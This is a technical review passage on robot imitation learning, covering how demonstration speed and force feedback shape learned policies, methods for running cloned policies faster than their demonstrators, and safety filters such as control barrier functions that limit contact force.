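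A robot can also be worse than a person at the same strategy. *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience* (Chen, Lessing and colleagues, 2025) describes operators who picked up a spoon by the edge of its head or dropped it into a rack from above. Both strategies worked for the operators but may be unreliable for a robot. The paper's method, Demo-SCORE, trains a policy on all the demonstrations and lets it try the task. A small classifier learns to separate the robot's successful attempts from its failures, then removes the demonstrations that resemble the failures. Retraining on the rest raised the success rate by 15 to 35 percentage points. However, the classifier learns only from success labels, so it isn't trained to remove successful demonstrations that involve hard impacts.

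Moon, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Retiming Robot Demonstrations with a Learned Speed Prior* that training a robot on only the fastest demonstrations produced little or no gain in speed and could make it much less reliable. A policy trained on all 412 demonstrations of stacking cups succeeded in 29 of 30 trials and took 6.0 seconds. A policy trained on roughly the shortest quarter succeeded in 9 of 30, and its successful attempts took 7.1 seconds. They also filtered DROID, a large collection of teleoperated episodes, down to the fastest 16,609 of 74,546. The selected episodes were 1.5 times as fast as the full set, but the resulting policy was only 1.07 times as fast and no more successful.

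A shortage of examples may explain the result with the cups, but it is unlikely to explain the DROID result. Selecting for speed does little to increase it, whatever the reason. By the impact formula, a policy that approaches 7% faster hits 7% harder, a small increase compared with other influences on force. This is an estimate, because Moon and colleagues report speed and smoothness but not contact forces.

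Mixing demonstrations from different operators also makes them less useful. In the nut task, Guo and colleagues found that a set split evenly between experienced and inexperienced operators needs about 1.38 times as many demonstrations as a set from experienced operators alone. That is 13% more than the 1.22 times expected if each demonstration were as useful in the mixed set as in a set from its own group. With 100 demonstrations and plenty of time, the policy trained on the mixed set succeeded 47% of the time, compared with 52% for the one trained on inexperienced operators alone. Mixing two experienced operators also lowered success compared with training on one of them, so differences in style seem to matter as well as differences in skill.

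Slow operators' demonstrations are also overrepresented in training, because the usual procedure draws short pieces of recording at random and a longer demonstration contains more pieces. In the half-and-half set, inexperienced operators supplied 66% of the pieces. Drawing from every demonstration with equal probability corrects the imbalance, but it did not remove the harm from mixing the two groups.

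### What changes when the operator can feel the contact

An operator who watches a screen cannot feel how hard the robot's fingers press. In a user study for *Prometheus* (2025), a teleoperation system with force feedback, people moving an egg used 36% less force with the feedback than without it. It is harder to tell whether gentler demonstrations produce a gentler policy, and few studies measure the force the policy applies.

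*HapCompass* (2026) describes a wearable motor that vibrates harder as contact force rises and turns to show the force's direction. Operators used it to insert a fragile wooden key into a tight lock, and the researchers trained a policy on 10 of these demonstrations. They trained a second policy on 10 demonstrations made with an ordinary handheld controller, which vibrates without showing direction. The first policy succeeded in 9 of 10 trials, with an average peak contact force of 24.6 N. The second succeeded in 6 of 10, with an average peak of 65.8 N. The first policy shifted the gripper when it sensed a force, while the second lacked this reaction and often kept pushing.

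That difference is large compared with the variation between trials. But each figure comes from a single training run, and the two devices also track the operator's hand differently, so direction may not explain the whole difference.

*ACE-F* (2025) compares operators more cleanly, because people used the same device with force feedback on and off. The device calculates the feedback from the gap between commanded and actual positions, the same signal that *Mind the Gap* feeds to the policy. *ACE-F* reports that in a simulated wiping task, operators with feedback took 6.9 seconds and always succeeded. Without it they took 10.1 seconds and succeeded 76% of the time, mostly failing because they pressed so hard that the arm reached a joint limit. Policies trained on 50 demonstrations with feedback succeeded in 75% of attempts, compared with 65% for those trained on 50 without it. The difference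 was larger on a lifting task, 95% against 60%, although operators had succeeded equally often with and without feedback. The recordings made with feedback may simply have been more consistent. Their effect on the policy's own contact force is unknown.

Operators who cannot feel the force they apply can use too little as well as too much. *HapticWorld* (2026), which presents a learned simulator in which people record demonstrations, found both errors when operators could not feel the torque.

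### Force-Modulated Dexterity

Instead of passing the force to the operator, a controller can correct the operator's command. Yuan, Held and colleagues (2026), in *Force-Modulated Dexterity*, built such a controller for an arm with a 22-joint hand. The operator wears a glove, and the robot measures forces at its wrist and fingers. For each task, the engineers choose the directions in which the robot may yield. In a direction with a force limit, the force error e is the number of newtons above that limit. The controller then shifts the command by a distance ξ that follows

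m·ξ″ + d·ξ′ + k·ξ = e

This is the equation of a mass on a damped spring, with m, d and k set in software. If the error stays constant, the shift settles at e/k. When the robot cuts paper, the knife may press on the surface with up to 3.5 N. A steady 5.5 N exceeds this limit by 2 N, so with k = 200 N/m, for example, the controller would raise the commanded position by 1 cm. The controller doesn't correct motion along the cut, so the knife keeps moving forward while it yields upwards and sideways. When the robot grips an object, the controller instead tracks a target force and presses harder if the fingers are too loose.

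Yuan and colleagues compared this with a stiff controller and with one that yielded in every direction.

| Task | Measure | Stiff | Yields everywhere | Yields selectively |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picking up a card | Success | 90.9% | 37.5% | 93.8% |
| Picking up a card | Time above the force threshold | 13.0% | 7.4% | 5.9% |
| Cutting paper | Average sideways force | 2.00 N | 1.61 N | 1.41 N |
| Cutting paper | Speed of the cut | 2.47 cm/s | 3.16 cm/s | 2.63 cm/s |
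| Turning a nut | Turns per attempt | 23.7 | 17.0 | 20.3 |
| Turning a nut | Time above the force threshold | 27.4% | 8.0% | 23.3% |
| Screwdriving | Turns per attempt | 4.2 | 14.6 | 34.7 |

Lower force did not slow the card or paper tasks, and card picking took 16.9 seconds instead of 22.1. Screwdriving improved most because the screwdriver slipped out of the screw less often. With the nut, the selective controller made 14% fewer turns and still spent almost a quarter of the time above the threshold, which is not a very good trade-off.

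Four people then recorded demonstrations with both the stiff and the selective controller. After ten minutes of practice, an hour of work on the nut produced 50 minutes of successful recordings with the selective controller and 30 with the stiff one. For screwdriving, the figures were 31 minutes with the selective controller and 12 with the stiff one.

The trained policy's success again depended on which recorded signal it learned from, in this case the operator's original command or the corrected command that the robot received. A policy trained on the original commands never lifted the card, even with the force controller running. Training on the corrected commands gave 67% success, against 56% for demonstrations made with the stiff controller, but over 18 trials that is a difference of only two successes. The rotating tasks give firmer evidence. Policies trained on corrected commands turned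 the nut 60.8 times per attempt instead of 24.5, and the screw 6.3 times instead of 0.6.

Yuan and colleagues measured force during teleoperation but scored the policies only on success and turns. This omission matters because the card policy, which was trained on corrected commands, ran with the stiff controller and without the force limit that had shaped its demonstrations. Any gentleness therefore depended on how well the policy had learned the corrections.

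### A robot that outruns its demonstrator

An awkward interface can make a competent person look slow. In *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human*, Li, Jain and colleagues (2025) had people use the buttons of a game controller to make a simulated arm grasp and lift a cube, moving it along one axis at a time. On the real arm, a policy cloned from 550 of these demonstrations took 100 seconds, while their method took 12. They report 11 seconds in the version published in 2026 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and in both versions they describe the result as ten times faster than cloning.

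One method uses demonstrations only to measure progress. A demonstrated state n steps before the goal gets a value of δⁿ. With δ = 0.95, a state 20 steps away has a value of 0.36, and one 10 steps away has a value of 0.60. The reward for each step is the increase in this value, and the robot learns which actions to take through RL.

A shortcut passes through states that no demonstration contains. Earlier methods of this type gave those states a value near zero, which discouraged the robot from trying the shortcut. Li and colleagues look for stretches of the robot's own attempts that begin and end in states where the value estimate is reliable, and fill in the values between them. If the robot gets from the state 20 steps away to the state 10 steps away in two moves, the state halfway counts as 15 steps away and gets a value of 0.46.

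At the same speed per axis, moving along three axes at once instead of one at a time can save at most two-thirds of the travel time. That would cut 100 seconds to about 33, so the rest of the gain must come from faster movement, shorter pauses or a more direct route. In other experiments, scripted or planned demonstrations used only 5% or 10% of the robot's action range, while the robot could use all of it. In a simulated maze, every action the trained policy took was outside the demonstrator's range, and the policy finished in about 103 steps instead of 264.

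Li and colleagues report success and the length of each attempt, but they did not measure contact force. On the cube task, the robot observes its gripper's position and opening, the cube's position and whether it holds the cube, so the reward cannot reflect a hard landing either. A state in which the fingers scrape the table could get the same filled-in value as one in free air. Li and colleagues also write that real demonstrators often work under tight limits "for safety and reliability". Their method cannot distinguish such a limit from a clumsy joystick and treats both as inefficiencies to overcome.

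### Is a slow demonstration a careful one?

Imitation largely limits a robot to the cautious speeds of its human demonstrators, as the robomimic policies show. *DemoSpeedup* (2025) assumes that slow demonstrations are the main reason cloned policies are slow.

In some studies, a lack of information or practice made people both slower and rougher when operating robots. The two expert operators in *HapCompass* took 12.9 seconds per key with vision alone, succeeded in 12 of 20 trials and had an average peak force of 98 N. With directional feedback, they took 11.6 seconds, succeeded every time and averaged 66 N. The forces varied widely between trials, but the wiping operators in *ACE-F* were also slower and pressed too hard without feedback. *Closing the Loop in Teleoperation* (2026) notes from earlier research that novices move more slowly and make more errors.

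Operators can be hasty too. In another *ACE-F* experiment, they had to put a can into a hole they could not see. Those with force feedback took 43 seconds and always succeeded, while those using a different device without feedback took 34 seconds but succeeded only half the time.

Some of the slowness near contact in teleoperated demonstrations is probably hesitation. Moon and colleagues trained a model to predict how fast people with handheld grippers would follow a teleoperated path. The model sped up the movement by a factor of 1.57 near grasps and releases, but only 1.28 in between. People holding the gripper themselves apparently need to slow down less near contact. But they also have a sense of touch and an arm that yields, and a robot that copies their pace may have neither.

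Demonstrations also show human care only in the situations they contain. In *Never Too Late for Force*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that contact forces can change sharply when a policy strays slightly from the recorded states, so recorded data misses most of the forces the policy will meet. Collecting human corrections while the robot ran worked better on all three of their tasks than training on a fixed set of recordings.

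A slow demonstration is weak evidence of a careful operator, but its slowness still protects the robot and the object. In the example collision from the first section, the peak force is 16 N at an approach speed of 0.05 m/s and 79 N at 0.25 m/s. A robot that learns from the demonstration inherits this protection even if the operator moved slowly only because of a bad joystick, and it loses the protection if the training method removes the delay.

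## Running an imitated policy faster than its demonstrations

The easiest way to speed up a cloned policy is to play its actions back faster. If a policy predicts 30 target positions a second and the robot runs through 50 a second, the same path takes three-fifths of the time, with no new data or training. In *RoboPace*, Shirasaka, Ohkawa and colleagues (2026) tried this on a two-armed robot that stacks cups and packs socks, and the robot succeeded in 4 of 50 trials.

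### Why faster playback fails

Let q(t) be the recorded joint position at time t. Playing the recording c times as fast gives q(ct), and differentiating shows what the motors then have to deliver:

- speed: c · q̇(ct)
- acceleration: c² · q̈(ct)

Doubling the speed of a motion requires four times the acceleration, so a motion that was well within the motors' limits may now exceed them. The arm also lags further behind its commanded position, as the first section described.

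Speeding up a robot's arm does not speed up everything else in the scene. In KinetIQ Ascend, for example, the gripper fingers closed too late when the arm moved faster. *SpeedTuning* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that has to grasp the tag of a tea bag at the right point in its swing, but the string does not swing faster when the robot moves faster. In a simulated task in *SAIL* (Arachchige, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a sped-up arm sometimes threw a can out of the workspace.

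These errors then change the policy's observations, because a trailing arm and a half-closed gripper produce images and joint readings that no demonstration contains. Arachchige and colleagues found that the policy may respond with an action chunk that is inconsistent with the previous one, which makes the motion jerky and increases the lag further.

Computing time also limits the speed. Suppose a policy needs 0.1 seconds to produce a chunk with 8 usable actions. Each action then has to last at least 12.5 milliseconds, or the robot runs out of actions before the next chunk arrives. So if the policy was trained on demonstrations recorded at 20 actions a second, it can run at most four times as fast, even if the motors can move faster.

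Faster playback doesn't always lower the success rate. On 120 simulated tasks, Moon and colleagues sped up an ordinary policy by a factor of 1.9, and its success rate rose from 46% to 53%. Each task had a time limit, so running faster alone could turn some failures into successes. But the hand's peak speed also rose, from 0.30 to 0.52 m/s, and by the impact formula, a collision at peak speed would have 1.7 times the force. *Does Imitation Learning Preserve Temporal Robustness in Dexterous Manipulation?* points out that benchmarks mostly vary the task, scene, objects or instructions, not the speed. A published success rate is therefore weak evidence of how the same policy would perform at twice the speed.

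### Thinning the demonstrations before training

Deleting every second frame of a recording makes it look like a demonstration at twice the speed. A policy trained on the remaining frames sees large steps between images during training, so fast motion at run time is familiar. *VOLT* (Ramirez Sanchez, Evans and colleagues, 2026) compared this with skipping actions at run time on a real Franka arm. Deleting frames before training produced the faster policies. But keeping only every fourth frame throughout the recordings sharply reduced success, because the robot missed the cup it should have grasped or knocked away the one it should have pushed.

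Researchers therefore remove more timesteps from some parts of a demonstration than from others, and their methods differ mainly in how they identify the parts the robot must perform carefully.

*DemoSpeedup* trains an ordinary policy on the original recordings, then removes frames according to the policy's *action entropy*, a measure of how much its predictions vary. It removes few frames where the policy always predicts nearly the same action, because the task probably needs precision there, and more where the predictions vary widely.

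Kim, Pahk and colleagues (2025), in *ESPADA*, object that entropy measures how much the demonstrations vary rather than how much precision a motion needs. Entropy is high when demonstrators grasped a part in several different ways, even though each grasp needed precision. It is also low in empty space, where the robot could safely hurry, if the demonstrators always took the same route. Their method tracks the distance between gripper and object in the video, and a language model labels each stretch of one demonstration as "casual" or "precision". An alignment algorithm copies the labels to the other demonstrations, and a separate rule marks every opening or closing of the gripper as precision.

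Distance to an object can also mislead. VOLT gives the whole video to a vision-language model, which labels the parts that need care. In one test, the robot carried a tower of loose wooden blocks in a straight line, far from any obstacle. The tower falls over if the arm moves too fast. SAIL's labelling rule marked the whole stretch as safe to speed up, DemoSpeedup switched back and forth, and only VOLT marked it as needing care. VOLT's results depend on the model and the prompt, though. On a plug-insertion task, it succeeded 63% of the time. With a smaller model the rate was 47%, and with a bare prompt and no examples it was 32%, because the labels let the robot speed up while it was still grasping.

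Cao, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *AdaTempo*, take the signal from the demonstrators themselves. Operators differ in overall speed but tend to slow down in the same places. The method lines up the demonstrations, ranks the phases of each from slowest (0) to fastest (1), and takes the median rank m for each phase. A confidence q between 0 and 1 falls when demonstrators disagree. The speed-up for that phase is

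c = c_min + (c_max − c_min) · m · q

before some smoothing. For a simulated insertion task, Cao and colleagues set c_min to 1.9 and c_max to 4.0. With q = 0.8, a fast phase with m = 0.9 runs 3.4 times as fast as the demonstrations. A cautious phase with m = 0.1 still runs 2.1 times as fast.

That lower bound, c_min, affects contact force. It was at least 1.6 in all eleven of their tasks, so the robot also speeds through the phases in which the operators took most care. ESPADA's two-armed simulation tasks and three of VOLT's five tasks likewise used a factor of two for precision segments. At that factor, if the arm tracks the thinned motion accurately, it touches the object at about twice the demonstrated speed, with about twice the peak force. Cao and colleagues also acknowledge that shared teleoperation habits may shape the tempo, so everyone may have slowed down in some places because the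 interface was awkward.

### Changing the speed at run time

SAIL leaves the demonstrations at their original pace and speeds up the trained policy. The robot runs at a slow preset rate during complex motion or when the gripper is about to open or close, and at a fast preset rate otherwise. The policy predicts a label for complex motion together with its actions, and a simple rule detects upcoming gripper movements. When the arm is tracking well, SAIL also steers each new chunk of actions to agree with the previous one. It turns this steering off if the tracking error is large, because the previous chunk no longer matches where the arm is.

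The system also trains on the positions the robot reached instead of the ones it was commanded to reach, and follows them with a *high-gain* controller, which corrects even small position errors with strong forces. This reduces lag in free air. On seven real tasks with ten trials each, SAIL succeeded in 48 of 70 trials, compared with 34 for a diffusion policy played back at five times the normal rate.

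The exception was wiping a whiteboard. SAIL took 10.4 seconds, compared with 14.5 for simple fast playback, but its success rate was 0.70, compared with 0.90 for fast playback. Arachchige and colleagues suspect that the high-gain controller could not adjust to sustained contact at the higher speed. Training on reached positions may have contributed, since the experiments in *Mind the Gap* showed that policies trained this way hardly press on a surface. The difference in success is only two trials out of ten, which is weak evidence for either explanation. SAIL's largest speed-up on a real robot, 3.2 times the demonstration speed, also comes from this task, while its speed-ups on the other six tasks were between 1.8 and 2.7.

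Kim, Kim and Lim (2026), in *Time Optimal Execution of Action Chunk Policies Beyond Demonstration Speed*, present RACE, a method that calculates execution speed instead of using preset rates. It *retimes* each chunk by keeping the path and calculating the fastest way to travel along it within the robot's physical limits. Like SAIL, it trains on the states the robot reached instead of the commands it received. It also searches several candidate chunks for one that fits the arm's current state.

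Staying within a robot's physical limits can matter more than speed. Moon and colleagues built a controller that never exceeds a predicted pace and slows down wherever the robot would otherwise exceed a limit on speed, acceleration or torque. Their default policy folded a towel within ten seconds in 4 of 30 trials with an ordinary controller and in 29 of 30 with the new one. In cup stacking, retiming the demonstrations to the pace of faster people cut the time from 6.0 to 3.5 seconds, and the robot again succeeded in 29 of 30 trials.

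### Learning the speed

*SpeedTuning* uses RL to choose the speed and leaves the path to the imitation policy. A second, small policy looks at the recent camera images and picks a multiplier v from a fixed list. Its reward at each step is

α · v^β + [task completed]

The exponent β has a large effect if the attempt ends as soon as the task succeeds. A path of L recorded steps takes L/v steps at speed multiplier v, so the speed term adds up to α · L · v^(β−1). This total is the same at every speed when β = 1, but doubles with each doubling of speed when β = 2. In the tea-bag task, the trained policy grasped the tag at twice the normal speed and threw the bag away at four times the normal speed. It slowed down for the grasp because a badly timed grasp fails. The reward contains no force term, so a hard landing doesn't reduce the reward unless it spoils the task.

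Hu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoSpeed*, avoid RL. During training, the algorithm stretches or compresses each recorded action chunk to several speeds, for example from 0.8 to 2.2 times the original. It then trains the policy on whichever version has the lowest

J = prediction error / (w + log h)

where h is the number of recorded steps that the chunk covers and w is a constant. With w = 1 and a chunk of 50 steps, the double-speed version wins if its prediction error is less than 14% higher. The robot therefore hurries where its future actions are easy to predict. Predictability is a reasonable guide to success, but a hard landing can be perfectly predictable.

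On four real tasks, the faster policy's success rate was 3 to 10 percentage points higher than the original's. Hu and colleagues report 20 trials per task, but percentages such as 77% and 33% fit 30 trials, not 20. If they ran 30, the faster policy succeeded in one to three more trials per task, so it was about as reliable as the original.

| Method | What decides the speed | Reported speed-up |
|---|---|---|
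| *DemoSpeedup* | Variation in predicted actions | Up to 3× |
| ESPADA | Meaning of the scene, distance to objects | About 2×, up to 3.6× |
| VOLT | Video of the whole demonstration | 2.1× on average, up to 2.6× |
| AdaTempo | Where demonstrators slow down | 2.0× on real robots, up to 3.6× in simulation |
| SAIL | Complex motion and gripper events | Up to 4× in simulation, 3.2× on real robots |
| RACE | The robot's physical limits | Up to 4× |
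| SpeedTuning | Reward for speed and success | Over 2.4× |
| AutoSpeed | Predictability of future actions | 1.8× on real robots |

The headline results behind all eight rows are success rates and times, not contact forces. The speed-ups don't rank the methods because they are measured against different baselines. For example, AdaTempo's 3.6× is relative to its demonstrations. The ordinary policy already ran at 1.5× the speed of the demonstrations, so the gain over that policy was about 2.4×, and success on that task fell from 95% to 83%.

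### RoboPace and the speed of contact

RoboPace, from October 2026, makes contact part of the retiming calculation. Let s run from 0 at the start of a chunk's path to 1 at its end. The path q(s) is fixed, and the method looks for the timing s(t) with the shortest duration T such that

- s never runs backwards, and starts at the speed the arm already has;
- every joint stays within its speed limit, |q̇ᵢ| ≤ v_max,i;
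- every joint stays within its acceleration limit, |q̈ᵢ| ≤ a_max,i;
- each hand moves no faster than v_contact wherever the method predicts contact.

Without the last condition, only physical limits constrain the retiming, so it has the same drawback as the bang-bang plans described earlier. The fastest timing pushes some joint to a limit almost everywhere along the path, including the last centimetre before the robot reaches a cup.

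The hand-speed condition limits how fast s may advance. If the hand travels ℓ′ metres per unit of s, then ṡ can be at most v_contact/ℓ′. For a chunk that moves the hand 20 cm at a uniform rate, setting v_contact to 0.02 m/s gives ṡ ≤ 0.1. The chunk would take at least ten seconds if all of it lay near contact.

Two detectors determine where the speed ceiling applies. A geometric model flags any point where a hand comes within 8 cm of the other hand or 2 cm of the table. A small network uses wrist-camera images to predict how many steps remain until the hand touches an object, and it triggers the ceiling 20 steps before the predicted contact, about two-thirds of a second at the recorded pace. On held-out recordings, it predicted the start of contact to within 0.03 seconds on average. The ceiling fades in and out over four steps so the arm doesn't brake abruptly.

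Shirasaka and colleagues ran five commands ten times each: putting a cup on a plate, putting socks in a container, and three stages of building a pyramid from cups. All versions used policies based on π0.5 and differed only in how they executed the actions.

| Execution | Successes in 50 trials |
|---|---|
| Uniform, 50 positions a second | 4 |
| Retimed by physical limits alone | 1 |
| Uniform, 10 positions a second | 22 |
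| RoboPace | 32 |

On four of the five commands, RoboPace took 45% to 59% of the time that slow playback needed. The gap between RoboPace's 32 successes and the totals for the two fast versions is far too large to be chance. Its lead over slow playback is less certain, because Shirasaka and colleagues tried three ways of blending each new chunk into the previous one, which gave 32, 27 and 25 successes, and reported the best of the three on those same trials. A fresh set of trials would probably give a smaller lead. The single success for physical limits alone doesn't show how well RACE works, because the test used RACE's retiming without its change to the training data.

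Slow playback is an easy baseline to beat on time, since it runs at a third of the recorded rate. The policies learned from people who held the gripper themselves. Their soft hands tolerate quick contact, so the demonstrated pace was too fast near objects rather than too slow. One recorded handover of a part between the two hands had 299 steps, which would last 10 seconds at the recorded rate but took 48 seconds.

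Contact speed mattered more than the blending schedule. Shirasaka and colleagues tested three ceilings on contact speed with six blending schedules on the second stage of the pyramid, running five trials for each combination.

| Hand-speed ceiling | Successes, all schedules | Successes, default schedule | Average time, by schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 m/s | 25 of 30 | 3 of 5 | 23 to 33 s |
| 0.02 m/s | 19 of 30 | 4 of 5 | 13 to 22 s |
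| 0.04 m/s | 7 of 30 | 2 of 5 | 8 to 10 s |

Five trials per setting are too few to choose between 0.01 and 0.02 m/s with the default schedule, where the order is the reverse of the overall trend. That trend is clear when the results are added up over the schedules, but it comes from one stage of one task. The robot could handle socks at 0.04 m/s, which is unsurprising because they are soft.

These numbers all measure task success, not damage. For safety, an operator stopped any trial that was about to end in a collision and recorded it as a failure. The failures therefore include both averted collisions and harmless errors, such as a cup put in the wrong place, and nobody measured the contact forces. For the example arm and surface in the first section, the impact formula gives a rough peak force of 6 N at 0.02 m/s and 13 N at 0.04 m/s, not counting any push from the motors. Forces that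 small could easily topple a paper cup without harming it, so the falling success rate may have little to do with breakage.

A contact that both detectors miss is more worrying. In the handover run, the hands reached almost 0.5 m/s when no contact was predicted, which corresponds to 158 N in the same example. The camera network had not learned to predict a new contact while the hand already held something, and the geometric model included the table but not the raised container on it. Neither detector would have slowed the arm before it placed the part, so the researchers stopped the run first. In the main trials, the same weakness instead kept a hand slow for as long as it carried an object.

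### Practising fast contact

Slowing down at contact doesn't help much when the robot is in contact throughout the task. In *Refinement of Accelerated Demonstrations via Incremental Iterative Reference Learning Control* (April 2026), Yamane, Beltran-Hernandez and colleagues instead let the robot practise the fast motion and correct it. They also measured force, which is unusual in attempts to move faster than the demonstrator.

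An operator first demonstrates the task slowly with a device that passes the contact force back to the hand. The robot then replays a thinned version and compares the position it reached with the one it should have reached. In one dimension, the correction is

new command = old command + 0.4 × (desired position − reached position)

If the arm falls 5 mm short at some moment, the next run's command for that moment is 2 mm further on. Starting at full speed causes large errors in the early runs, which is dangerous when the tool is touching something. The team therefore started at twice the demonstrated speed and worked up to ten times. They did three runs at each speed and carried the corrected commands over to the next, which takes 27 runs for each demonstration.

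When the robot wiped a whiteboard at ten times the demonstrated speed, the refined motion erased the line, while plain fast playback left most of it. When the robot put a peg into a hole with 2 mm of clearance, the root-mean-square contact force was 5.5 N at both three and ten times the demonstrated speed. When the robot practised at ten times the speed from the start, the force was 6.0 N on its last successful run, and the next attempt triggered the arm's *protective stop*, a built-in halt that responds to excessive load.

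So contact at high speed does not have to raise the average force, at least when the robot can rehearse the exact motion. But a low average does not rule out high peaks, since a 20 N spike lasting 20 milliseconds would raise a two-second average of 5.5 N by at most 0.2 N. Each condition was also run only once, and there was no force figure for plain fast playback to compare with.

Policies trained on the refined recordings inserted the peg in all 20 attempts from each of three starting positions, two of them new. They erased only about 65% of the line in the whiteboard task, where the team had stopped raising the speed at six times that of the demonstrations.

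The paper also explains a risk in SAIL's use of high-gain control, which can produce excessive contact force and trigger a protective stop. When Yamane and colleagues tried such a controller during teleoperation, the robot stopped as soon as it touched the surface. A fast arm needs stiffness to stay on its path in free air, but by the spring relation from the previous section, the same stiffness turns small position errors into large forces once the arm touches something. Success rate alone would still favor the stiffer arm in a simulated task from AutoSpeed, where one arm passes a cube to the other. Faster motion lowered the success rate from 72% to 64%, and a high-gain controller raised it to 78%.

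### Where speed is cheap and where it is costly

In free space, moving fast adds little risk as long as the arm can brake in time. Suppose a plug has to travel 50 cm to a socket, and the demonstrator moved at 0.1 m/s throughout, taking 5 seconds. Doubling the speed everywhere cuts this to 2.5 seconds, but the plug arrives at 0.2 m/s, which produces a peak force of 63 N in the example from the first section. If the robot instead moves at 0.4 m/s for the first 48 cm and 0.02 m/s for the last 2 cm, it takes about 2.2 seconds, plus a moment for braking, and the peak force is 6 N. The second plan is faster and gentler, provided the robot has located the socket to within 2 cm.

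VOLT's plug-insertion test followed this pattern. The robot kept the demonstrated pace in the segments labelled as precise and tripled it elsewhere. The average time fell from 46.1 to 19.3 seconds, and the success rate rose from 53% to 63%.

The gain from this approach depends on how much of the task is spent in contact. If contact takes up a fifth of the task and the rest runs four times as fast, the whole task runs 2.5 times as fast. If contact takes up four-fifths, as it might in wiping a board or turning a nut, the same speedup makes the whole task only 1.2 times as fast. Any further gain has to come from faster contact, where SAIL's success rate fell below that of simple playback and Yamane and colleagues needed 27 rehearsals of a single motion.

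## Safety filters and recovery policies

RoboPace slows a hand near contact, but it still follows the policy's path, even into something the robot should never touch. A *safety filter* can change the action. At each step the policy outputs an action, and a model predicts whether it would take the robot out of a set of safe states. If it would, the filter instead sends the motors the closest action to it that keeps the robot inside the set. Otherwise the filter sends the original action. The filter checks every step, unlike a constraint budget, which limits an average over many attempts.

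### How a filter corrects an action

Many filters use a *control barrier function*, a safety margin h that is positive inside the safe set, zero at its edge and negative outside. The filter allows only actions that satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −αh

The filter allows only actions that keep the safety margin from shrinking faster than α times its current size per second. With α = 2 and 50 steps a second, the margin can lose at most 4% per step. From the allowed actions, the filter picks the one nearest to the policy's proposal, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as a projection.

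Suppose a hand moves towards a wall at speed v, and h is the distance left. Then h shrinks at the rate v, so the condition becomes v ≤ αh.

| Distance to the wall | Speed limit, α = 2 | Speed limit, α = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 cm | 0.40 m/s | 2.00 m/s |
| 15 cm | 0.30 m/s | 1.50 m/s |
| 3 cm | 0.06 m/s | 0.30 m/s |
| 1 cm | 0.02 m/s | 0.10 m/s |

If the policy commands 0.3 m/s throughout, the filter with α = 2 starts to slow the hand at 15 cm. The hand then takes 1.35 seconds to reach 1 cm, compared with 0.47 seconds without the filter. With α = 10, the filter starts to slow the hand at 3 cm, and moving from 15 cm to 1 cm takes 0.51 seconds.

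A larger α requires harder braking. A hand that follows the limit decelerates at αv, so at 0.3 m/s it decelerates at 0.6 m/s² for α = 2 and at 3 m/s² for α = 10. An arm that travels at 1 m/s and can brake at 5 m/s² needs an α of 5 or less, because a larger α would require harder braking than the motors can deliver.

### Why filtered robots get slow or stuck

A filter can also stop a robot completely. This can happen when the goal is directly behind a pillar and the policy steers straight toward the goal. The filter removes only the excess speed toward the pillar. Since the proposed action has no sideways component, the robot slows to a halt in front of the pillar. A policy trained without the filter will keep proposing the same action.

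Tasks that require contact are harder still. In the wall example, the hand never reaches the wall because each step closes only a fraction of the remaining distance. That works when the robot should avoid the wall, but the same rule would prevent it from plugging something into a socket.

The margin can instead be defined by force, as h = 60 N minus the current force, which allows contact. But before the hand touches anything, the force is zero and moving doesn't change it, so the filter permits any speed. When the hand first touches the example surface from the first section, whose stiffness is 50,000 N/m, the speed limit with α = 10 drops to 0.012 m/s. A 2 kg hand that arrives at 0.25 m/s passes 60 N in under 6 milliseconds, while a filter that runs 50 times a second acts only every 20 milliseconds. The usual proofs also assume that the dynamics change smoothly, which isn't true at contact.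 A practical solution is to limit speed or energy before contact begins.

### CBF-RL, training with the filter on

*CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) applies a safety filter while the policy trains in simulation, so the policy learns the limits and can later run without the filter. Running a filter on a real humanoid takes computing time at every step and requires accurate estimates of the robot's state, which noisy sensors don't provide.

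The simulated robot carries out the corrected action, and a reward term penalises the proposed action. One part of the penalty measures how far the proposed action violated the barrier condition. The other grows with the distance between the proposed and corrected actions but levels off at 1. With only one barrier condition, a short formula gives the corrected action, so thousands of simulated robots can train in parallel without a numerical solver.

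To isolate the effects of the two components, Yang and colleagues trained policies to move a dot to a goal on a flat map with obstacles, then tested each version on 1,000 random maps.

| Used in training | Success with the filter on | Success with the filter off |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Reward only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Neither | not tested | 51.4% |

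A policy trained with the filter alone did worse once the filter was removed than a policy with no safety training, apparently because it had learned to rely on the filter's corrections. Policies trained with both the reward term and the filter learned the limits mainly from the reward term, since adding the filter raised success by less than a percentage point. The filter mattered more when the researchers added random disturbances to the motion, where the combination reached 91.7% without a run-time filter and the reward term alone reached 87.6%.

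Switching off the filter still raised the best policy's failure rate from 1.0% to 7.3%. The method also requires choosing a penalty weight. In this test, the safety term had a weight of 100, while reaching the goal earned a reward of 1.

Yang and colleagues then trained a Unitree G1 humanoid. For obstacle avoidance, h was the distance between the robot and the nearest obstacle, which the system treated as a cylinder. Without a filter, the real robot steered around obstacles even when its velocity command pointed straight at them. For stairs, h was the distance between the swinging foot and the next riser. The trained policy climbed steps 30 cm high without seeing them, while a policy trained without the barrier terms caught its feet and stumbled.

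The stair reward also included a changed foot-clearance term and a penalty on foot force, so the barrier may not be the only cause of the result. Yang and colleagues describe these runs without giving success rates, and the runs are much weaker evidence than the results on the 1,000 maps.

### ContactRL, an energy limit for handovers

ContactRL allows contact and rewards the robot for keeping it gentle. With the reward described earlier, contact force still exceeded 50 N in 13% of simulated handovers. Mulkana and colleagues then added a penalty for abrupt changes and a term that encourages large steps far from the hand and small ones close to it. The share fell to 0.2%, and this version also had the fastest safe completion time. Doubling the weight on force without these terms had made the robot overly cautious.

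They compared the full reward with two constrained methods over 1,000 simulated attempts.

| Method | Success | Time | Average force | Attempts above 50 N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContactRL | 87.2% | 0.50 s | 9.9 N | 0.2% |
| Constrained Policy Optimization | 33.3% | 0.35 s | 6.1 N | 2.4% |
| Lagrange multiplier | 55.6% | 1.08 s | 14.8 N | 0.2% |

The rate of 0.2% doesn't quite match the single violation that they also report, but violations were rare on either count.

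On a real UR3e arm, they added a barrier on kinetic energy, with the margin

h = 0.30 J − ½mv²

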